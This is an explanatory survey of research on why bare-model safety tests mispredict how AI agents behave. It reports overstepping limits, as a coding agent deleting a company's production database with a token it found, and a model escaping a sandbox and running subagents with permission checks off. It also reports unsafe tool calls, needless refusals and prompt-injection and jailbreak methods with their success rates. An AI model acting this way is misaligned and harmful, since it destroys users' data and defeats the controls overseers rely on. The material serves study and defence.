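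Nawal and colleagues made that comparison with their web-page tool, asking models either to use a page for something harmful or to summarize the same page. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1 fetched it for 44% and 99%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 38% and 93%. These models did not avoid the tool in general. Cartagena and Teixeira's table covers different models, but this result makes it likely that some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's restraint was also specific to harmful requests.

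Command R 7B had the lowest divergence in Gupta and colleagues' table, partly because it called tools less often in general. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. An operator who needed the model to use tools might write a prompt that increased its tool use and removed its apparent safety.

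A model can also give a harmful answer without calling a tool. Mistral-7B declined to fetch the page in 273 of Nawal and colleagues' harmful runs, then gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of them. Scoring only the calls would have ranked it as the safest of their seven open models, even though its overall rate of harmful responses was 67%, among the highest.

### Attacks that work on the model but fail in the agent

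Not every comparison makes the agent look worse. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in an unrelated paper also titled *Mind the Gap*, attacked GPT-OSS-20B both directly and inside a six-agent sales assistant. They started with 38 harmful objectives that the model refused when asked plainly. After a second model rewrote the prompts over several rounds, the model on its own complied with 15 of the 38 (39.5%).

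The team then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the assistant's run. The prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average as user messages and 40% as tool results. The 57% comes only from prompts that had already worked on the bare model, so comparing it with the bare model's 39.5% doesn't show that the agent is more vulnerable. These prompts in fact worked less reliably inside the agent than they had on the bare model. Some of the drop may be chance, because a prompt that worked once need not work again. When the team repeated successful attacks developed inside the agent, their success rate fell by 50 to 80%.

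Attacks on other objectives succeeded only inside the agent. The team took 15 objectives on which the direct attacks had failed and rewrote the prompts anew at each of the 29 points. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average at points that involved a tool call and 37% elsewhere. These attacks had five rounds of rewriting instead of four, and many more places to succeed, so the agent setting may not account for all the extra successes. The judge also scored whether the text was harmful, not whether the agent made a forbidden call. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a list of prompts that break the bare model is a poor guide to what breaks the agent, because it includes some that fail against the agent and misses others that work.

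### Why refusal transfers only in part

Researchers can look for the cause inside open-weight models. At each layer, a model represents its input as a vector of numbers. Gupta and colleagues averaged these vectors over harmful chat requests and over benign ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction associated with refusal. The strength of the refusal signal is the projection x · r, where r is that direction scaled to length one and x is the vector just before the model starts its reply.

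With tools present, the signal on harmful requests weakened in four of the five models (all but Llama). Its strength also predicted behaviour fairly well. In random pairs of one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

If the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues reset the signal in each tool run to its value on the matching chat request. This eliminated 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. The models mostly stopped calling tools rather than making safer calls, and 80 to 96% of the calls that remained were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further until it removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90%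 of calls on benign requests.

The signal thus seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts, which fits the importance of tool use in the behavioural results. However, the signal is an imperfect tool, because removing its direction from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse harmful chat requests more often, while removing a pure refusal signal should make them refuse less often.

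*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that the models' internal vectors still indicated whether a request was harmful when tools were present. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often with tools than in chat, and the gap was widest for requests that measured as only mildly harmful. The paper's explanation is that a model with tools still represents the harm but refuses only when the level of harm is higher.

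Training on written refusals can still help agents refuse harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training data contained no tool calls. Afterwards, the share of new harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

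The other four models fared worse. Llama-3.2-3B fetched pages for harmless requests less often, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped fetching them, and Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call text. The experiment used one training recipe and one random seed per model, so it cannot show how often such training would succeed. It does rule out the strong claim that written refusal and tool use are separate skills, because training some models to refuse in writing greatly changed how they used tools. A developer would have to test the tool calls to find out which models are affected.

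## What the surrounding software puts in front of the model

In most of the experiments so far, the user's request reached the model intact, with tools and instructions around it. Many harnesses also change the request by adding instructions, pasting in documents from a search, or splitting the task into pieces and sending each piece to a separate model call. The model then answers something other than what the user typed, so results from testing the user's own wording may no longer apply.

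Gringras measured the effect of such changes in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using six models as their developers served them in February 2026. Each model received the same 2,617 questions in a direct call and through three harness designs, for 62,808 answers in total. The revision of 1 October 2026 analyses 60,112 of these. It excludes the other 2,696, including 2,000 that were recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's but had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before collecting data, Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, the main analysis and a 2-percentage-point margin within which a harness would count as making no practical difference.

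The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ has questions about short passages involving people from different social groups, and often the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, a user states a view and then asks the model to pick an opinion. The last benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and models get credit for answering 375 harmless prompts that may look dangerous and for refusing 125 harmful ones. The first three are multiple-choice. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark, so a score pooled across them is only a rough summary.

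### Three harness designs

In the ReAct design, the model writes a thought, chooses an action and reads the result, up to five times. It could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. If the model used no tool, the harness did not call it again. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with tool-use records contained a tool call, so the rest were effectively a single model call with a different prompt.

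In the critic design, the model first answers the question. A second call to the same model, with different instructions, then checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise its answer once.

In map-reduce, one model call breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate worker calls answer these, and each worker receives only its own sub-question. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question and the workers' answers, then chooses the final answer.

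Pooled across models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct calls. ReAct and the critic each lowered that rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the registered margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more failed answer for every 14 questions. The table shows each model's safe rate in direct calls and the change in points under each harness.

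| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Map-reduce lowered the scores of Opus and DeepSeek by about 15 points each and barely affected Llama or Gemini. The gap between Opus and Gemini is about 4 points when the models are tested directly, but about 21 inside the map-reduce harness.

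### What the averages hide

The same results look different when split by benchmark. This table pools the models and counts only questions that got a usable answer both in the direct call and in the harness.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

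The critic's pooled effect was small because it clearly hurt performance on BBQ and clearly improved it on TruthfulQA. The loss on BBQ came mostly from excess caution. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage gave the answer, but rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on ambiguous questions.

The wording of the review instructions can produce this pattern by itself. In a follow-up, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Pressing the models hard to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Pressing them to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by up to 18.7 points (Llama). Adding a "check for bias" step may therefore produce many more wrong answers with one model and few more with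 another.

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average by less than half a point, but two models shifted sharply in opposite directions. The share of questions to which Opus 4.6 gave the independent answer fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% in direct calls to 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

One possible reason is that Opus repeated details about the user more often than Llama did when writing sub-questions. The original questions describe the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus included some of these details in half of its sets of sub-questions, compared with a quarter for Llama. Opus gave the independent answer 18.7% of the time when it repeated such details and 46.0% when it did not. Llama showed a similar gap. Gringras found this pattern after seeing the data, and the questions that led a model to repeat the details may differ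 in other ways, so this explanation still needs testing.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

The large losses under map-reduce have a better-supported cause, which is that the workers rarely received the answer options. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the question given to the splitting step contained answer options, but the options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third. The workers were therefore usually answering an open question, and the reducer had to turn their answers into a choice among the options.

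Gringras tested whether this mattered by putting the answer options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and running five models on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
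| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Together, the five models gave 173 fewer safe answers under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Opus to 0% for Llama. The note to consider the options may also have helped, so the missing options alone may explain somewhat less than 60% of the drop.

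Two other comparisons support this. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning is not the cause. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's own map-reduce chain lost 28 points, while one built in LangChain, a popular agent framework, lost only 4. The LangChain workers also saw the original question. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and an operator would document both chains as "map-reduce".

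### Multiple-choice and open answers

Losing the options matters because models can score quite differently on the same question without them, as the first section described. The full comparison covers 220 questions and five models. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, on the two knowledge tests, correct.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
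| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on all three safety benchmarks are higher in open-ended form than in multiple-choice form, and the format can change which model scores best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% independent answers to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led in open-ended form, 75.0% to 60.0%.

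These gaps make the map-reduce loss hard to interpret as a loss of safety. DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% in direct calls to 28.9% under map-reduce, but in the format comparison it gave no unsafe answers to open-ended BBQ questions. A likely explanation is that the harness separated the question from the option "the passage does not say", and the benchmark recorded the resulting confused answers as bias. On the multiple-choice tests, the scoring program also could not find an answer in 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce replies and counted them all as unsafe. Leaving out unreadable replies reduces Opus's loss on those tests from 14.7 points to 10.7.

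Part of the measured loss therefore comes from the test format, because a multiple-choice test assumes that whoever answers can see the choices. The loss still matters to operators, since a harness that drops answer options may also drop a condition the user set, or the sentence that shows a request is harmful. The refusal benchmark, which has no options to lose, gives some reason for concern. Its score rose under map-reduce because models refused fewer harmless prompts. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful prompts, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Because the benchmark has three harmless prompts for every harmful one, the combined score can improve while the model becomes easier to misuse.

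Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding", because harness effects vanished once the format was held constant. The October revision withdraws that inference. The harness in the format comparison gave every worker the whole question, so the comparison could not show what happens when workers get fragments. It does show that extra calls do little harm by themselves. In multiple-choice form, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the extra calls. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with them and 843 without. The format gap on BBQ also changed, from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the revision, so anyone citing the study should check which version a figure comes from.

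### How much the harness explains

Gringras also found that harness design explains 0.5% of the variation among the 60,112 answers, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%, about 33 times as much. This result challenges the view that the harness matters more than everything else.

A harness can lower the safe rate substantially and still explain little of the variance, partly because each answer is either safe or not and most of the variation is between individual questions, which average rates can't explain. Suppose the study had included only direct calls and map-reduce, with safe rates of 75.9% and 68.6%. Each rate is 3.65 points from their midpoint, so the harness contributes a variance of 0.0365², or about 0.0013. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a mean near 72% is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. A drop of 7.3 points, enough to make many operators reconsider a design,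 would therefore explain about 0.7% of the variance.

The 0.5% for harness design counts only a harness's average effect across all models and benchmarks, so opposite effects also cancel out. On TruthfulQA, the critic raised DeepSeek's score by 9.7 points and map-reduce lowered it by 37.8. Differences in a harness's effect between benchmarks explain a further 1.5%, and differences between models a further 0.5%. The 15.1% mostly reflects how hard the tests are. In direct calls, models passed 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions, but an operator can learn little from that gap about either the model or the harness.

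Still, a bare-model score can be useful with some harnesses. ReAct and the critic pass the whole question to the model, and neither changed any model's pooled score by as much as 4 points. For designs like these, the direct score was a fair first estimate of the overall score, though a poor one for some single benchmarks. For example, the critic lowered GPT-5.2's BBQ score by 11.9 points.

That evidence covers a narrow kind of agent. The ReAct harness had no web search, no outside data and nothing it could damage, and all four benchmarks score text rather than actions. A configuration error also capped harness replies at 1,024 tokens (word fragments) instead of the planned 2,048. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and small choices in prompts or answer extraction could have favoured it. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss falls from 7.3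 points to 5.6 but remains clear, and the small losses under ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant.

### What retrieved text does to refusal

Gringras left out retrieval, in which the harness searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. Operators use it to give a model current or private information, and it improves factual answers. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, May 2025) tested how retrieval affects refusal. The paper is more than a year and a half old, and its five models were small even then.

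The researchers compared eight configurations: the ordinary model called directly, a version altered to remove its refusals, and three retrieval agents (one searching Wikipedia and two searching the web), each with and without an added safety prompt. GPT-4o-mini had no altered version. Two of the four benchmarks contain harmful requests, and the table shows how often each model refused them when called directly, in the Wikipedia agent, and in one of the web agents.

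| Model | XSTest: direct | Wikipedia | Web | SafeArena: direct | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 90% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 75% | 68% | 57% |

Refusals fell in every case, by 7 to 41 points. The added safety prompt usually recovered part of the loss, but with GPT-4o-mini and Wikipedia it lowered refusals on XSTest further, to 76%.

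The paper claims that retrieval agents often behave less safely than models with their refusals removed. On the harmful requests in XSTest and SafeArena, none of the three agents refused less often than the altered models. But a fourth agent, which ran only on Llama-3.2-3B and searched Wikipedia by similarity of meaning, refused 68% of the XSTest requests and 36% of the SafeArena ones, against 78% and 54% for the altered model. On the other two benchmarks, which ask about social groups, some agents also refused less often than the altered models. An agent that fails to refuse does not always give a harmful answer. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning free of harmful content, and the Wikipedia agents' average stayed above 4.2 on XSTest for all five models but fell as low as 3.6 on SafeArena, for Mistral.

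Refusal rates fell less for larger models on XSTest. Among four sizes of Gemma, the smallest (1 billion parameters) refused 99% of harmful requests directly and 68% with Wikipedia, while the largest (27 billion) refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, though, the largest model's refusal rate still fell from 91% to 70%.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drop. With Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document produced most of it, and adding documents or making the search more accurate changed little. They concluded that retrieved text weakens refusal whatever it contains. The experiment can't establish that, because the agents were also instructed to search and answer, and no condition used irrelevant text. Two papers from 2026 did test irrelevant text, and their results contradict the conclusion.

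*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless articles. It inserted the articles directly, so search quality could not affect the results. All five models gave the most harmful answers when an article contained the answer. They answered between 6 and 26% of the questions correctly without documents, and between 41 and 91% with that article. A model may therefore seem safe without documents partly because it lacks the knowledge to do harm, which a document can supply.

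Random articles made every model safer than having no documents at all, so longer prompts alone do not weaken refusal. But the articles also changed why models refused. Without documents, Phi-4 refused to answer a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. When given articles about gardening, it replied instead that the documents did not mention the subject. An operator who tests an agent on an unrelated document collection could see many refusals of this kind, which could stop as soon as the collection covers the topic.

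When the articles were on the right topic but lacked the answer, the rate of harmful answers returned to roughly the no-document rate or below for three models, stayed slightly above it for Phi-4, and rose clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information, then used its own knowledge to give a method for dispersing a chemical agent.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied this effect in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and had a judge model rate the replies of eight open-weight models from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). None of the pages had been altered to include a prompt injection. The average rating was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 when the model used a tool to fetch a relevant page, and 1.72 when the fetched page was off topic. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average,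 to 2.25. For instance, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a page, but wrote a detailed one when given a fire warden's page on emergency procedures. The harmful details in such replies often did not appear on the page, which suggests that the topic led the model to use what it already knew.

The page's topic mattered more than how the harness delivered it. The average rating was 2.47 when the same text was pasted into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page for a harmless request before receiving the harmful one. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful purpose is less likely to refuse afterwards. When summaries replaced full pages, the average was still 0.58 above the rating without a page.

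The two papers' results agree for the three models they share. Relevant pages without harmful instructions made Qwen2.5-7B clearly more compliant and had little effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's rating in the web-page test is less reliable because nearly half of its agent runs produced only a tool call. Four of the eight models in that test were versions of Qwen, and the three smallest of these had the largest increases, so the average probably overstates the effect for other families.

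The effect was also much weaker in most of the closed models. Pages with warnings raised the average rating by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which already refused almost everything. The increase was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that Nawal and colleagues grouped with the closed ones. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating rose by 0.39, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 0.61, more than the open-weight average of 0.45. An operator adding search to a product could not assume that a closed model would be unaffected.

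## Which actions the system permits and blocks

A model's attempt to do something harmful has no effect until the surrounding system carries it out. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a company's database. If its credentials cover only test data, the database returns an error and nothing is lost. If the harness forbids deletions, it blocks the request, and an engineer can find the attempt in a log. If the credentials cover everything and nobody has to confirm, the deletion succeeds. A test of the model alone would give the same result for all three systems.

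In the formula h_t = a_t × b_t × c_t, permissions set b_t and later checks set c_t. Both can reduce harm even if a_t stays the same, as Cartagena and Teixeira's blocking rules did.

### What each control changes

| Control | What it does | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the tools, data and credentials its task needs | b_t, and also a_t if the harness no longer offers the tool |
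| Read-only access | Allows look-ups but no changes | b_t for changes |
| Sandbox | Runs the agent's code in an isolated environment | b_t for anything outside it |
| Spending limit | Refuses payments above a set amount | b_t above the limit |
| Human approval or automated review | Has a person or a program examine an action before it runs | c_t |
| Reversibility | Keeps backups or delays deletion so that someone can undo the action | c_t if the repair comes before any damage, otherwise the size of the loss |

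Each control has a weakness. A read-only agent can't delete patient records, but it can leak them if it can also send email. A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, so an operator would also need to keep a running total. In the payment experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model sometimes split $2,000 into two transfers. Sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out.

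The formula also makes permissions look more separate from the model than they are, because a capable model may find a way around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a case in which the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found the model working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting subagents with the checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but they mean that a value of b_t measured with one model may be too low for a more resourceful one.

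### How a coding agent deleted a production database

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane, the company's founder, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and all the backups stored with it.

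According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production volumes, which PocketOS had not realized. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the deletion removed both.

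The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that when Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it described skipping basic checks and guessing which environment the deletion would affect. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that details supplied by the chatbot may be unreliable. A model asked to explain a disaster will give a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The token's scope and the backups' location do not depend on that account.

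A token limited to web domains would have made b_t zero for this deletion, and the agent would have received an error. A confirmation step would have lowered c_t by giving someone a chance to stop the deletion. Backups on a separate volume would have changed neither factor, but PocketOS could have restored its data sooner. Testing Opus 4.6 might show how often the model takes destructive shortcuts, but not that a token in PocketOS's files had far more authority than the company thought.

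ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Jake Cooper, chief executive of the provider, Railway, helped restore the lost data within an hour of joining the public discussion. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours. Preventing a repeat would still require PocketOS to keep broad tokens out of the agent's reach and Railway to offer narrower tokens or delay deletions.

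### How often people catch a dangerous command

A confirmation prompt would have saved PocketOS's database only if someone had read the prompt. Critics often object that people click through approval prompts by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

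Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the test software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose. But even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

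Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person also review everything the classifier allowed would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that ran only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Testers missed 86% of all the dangerous commands but 95% of those that got past the classifier. When a person is the last check, c_t depends on the second figure.

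In System B from the earlier example, about 5.8% of runs cause harm without any check. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers would reduce that to about 5.0%, and the classifier would reduce it to about 0.7%, assuming each catches the same share of B's unsafe actions as it did in the study.

People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste or technical judgment rather than danger, but they show that users read plans. An operator might get more careful review by asking users about a few consequential decisions than by asking about every command.

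Users also weaken permissions over time. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that have much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that tests an agent with the default permission prompts may therefore be testing a configuration that many of its developers no longer use.

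*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's intent was clear but the proper scope or risk of the action was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions across 128 such scenarios. Many of these were file edits, which never reached the classifier. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on production traffic. The test scenarios were ambiguous by design, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, but the classifier clearly does much better on obvious dangers than on doubtful ones.

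Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known examples.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

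At Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of one or more software containers) and delete running training jobs. The attempt resembles the one at PocketOS.

### Exposure to prompt injection

The PocketOS agent caused its damage without any attacker. Prompt injection adds one, and it needs two things from the system: outside text for the agent to read and a tool worth misusing. For harm of this kind, a_t can be split further:

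a_t = r_t × f_t

Here r_t is the chance that the agent has an attacker's text in its context at step t, and f_t is the chance that it then tries to carry out the attacker's instructions. A bare-model test includes no web pages or emails that could contain such text, so r_t is zero, and it gives the model no tools to act with. The test therefore gives no information about f_t, however many prompts the model passes. Researchers can paste a hostile document into a prompt to see how the model replies, but they must also give it tools to find out what it would do.

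The operator largely determines r_t. An agent that reads only its company's own price list gives an outside attacker little opportunity, while an agent that sorts incoming email reads text from anyone who knows the address. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes them.

Even when attackers always get their text in front of the model, their success rate can depend heavily on the application. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one open-weight model in three simulated applications without any defence. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time in Slack (a workplace chat program), 19% in banking and 0% in a workspace application, so no single injection rate would describe that model. The 0% applies only to the attacks tested, and a different attacker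 might do better.

The way an agent organizes its work also changes f_t. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination. In the ReAct design, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average. When the agent wrote a plan first and used it as a guide, the average fell to 79.05%. Every model except DeepSeek-V3 improved. A plan helps a model notice that an injected instruction doesn't belong to the task, but this design doesn't force the model to follow the plan.

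### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does enforce the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. One model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address. A custom interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

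Suppose a user asks the system to email a report to the address in a document that an attacker has edited. If the attacker added an instruction to delete files, the system deletes nothing, because the plan contains no deletion and the model that reads the document can't add one. If the attacker replaced the address, the plan still sends an email, but the interpreter tracks where the address came from, so a policy can forbid sending the report to an address from an untrusted source. CaMeL reduces a_t by keeping injected text from influencing the choice of actions, and reduces b_t through its policies.

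The attacker can still corrupt information. If the document contains a false sales figure, the report may repeat it. The design also works poorly for some tasks. If a user requests "do whatever this support ticket asks", CaMeL can plan little before reading the ticket, and it treats the ticket's text as untrusted.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against injection attacks, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to multi-agent systems, calls the loss in completed tasks "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In such a system, one agent may pass injected text to another. CaMeL treats that text as untrusted when it arrives through a tool's output, so the text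 can't redirect the receiving agent either.

*Progent* (2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. An operator writes rules that allow or forbid each tool under stated conditions, and a language model can add rules for each request and update them during the run. In its AgentDojo tests, Progent always allowed harmless read-only tools so that the agent could gather information. The rules lower b_t because the harness blocks any call they do not allow, though the model may still follow an injected instruction.

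*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports an independent test of Progent on one model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in about 26% of cases, averaged over the three applications. With Progent, the average was 4.2%, and in Slack the rate fell from 58% to 10.8%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The paper does not conclude that Progent resists adaptive attacks in general, because a lower rate against a supposedly stronger attack may just mean that the attack was weak.

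*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two gaps in Progent. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent lie to its user. Its protection is also only as good as its rules, which people write imperfectly. Letting a model update the rules saves work, but an attacker's text in a tool result may then lead the model to loosen a restriction.

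### One model on several product surfaces

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 lets readers compare the model's injection results across products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a successor in November. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser, it is auto mode, which combines probes with the classifier.

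| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguard | Scenarios, no safeguard | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguard | Scenarios, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use through the screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
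| Browser, in Claude Cowork | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

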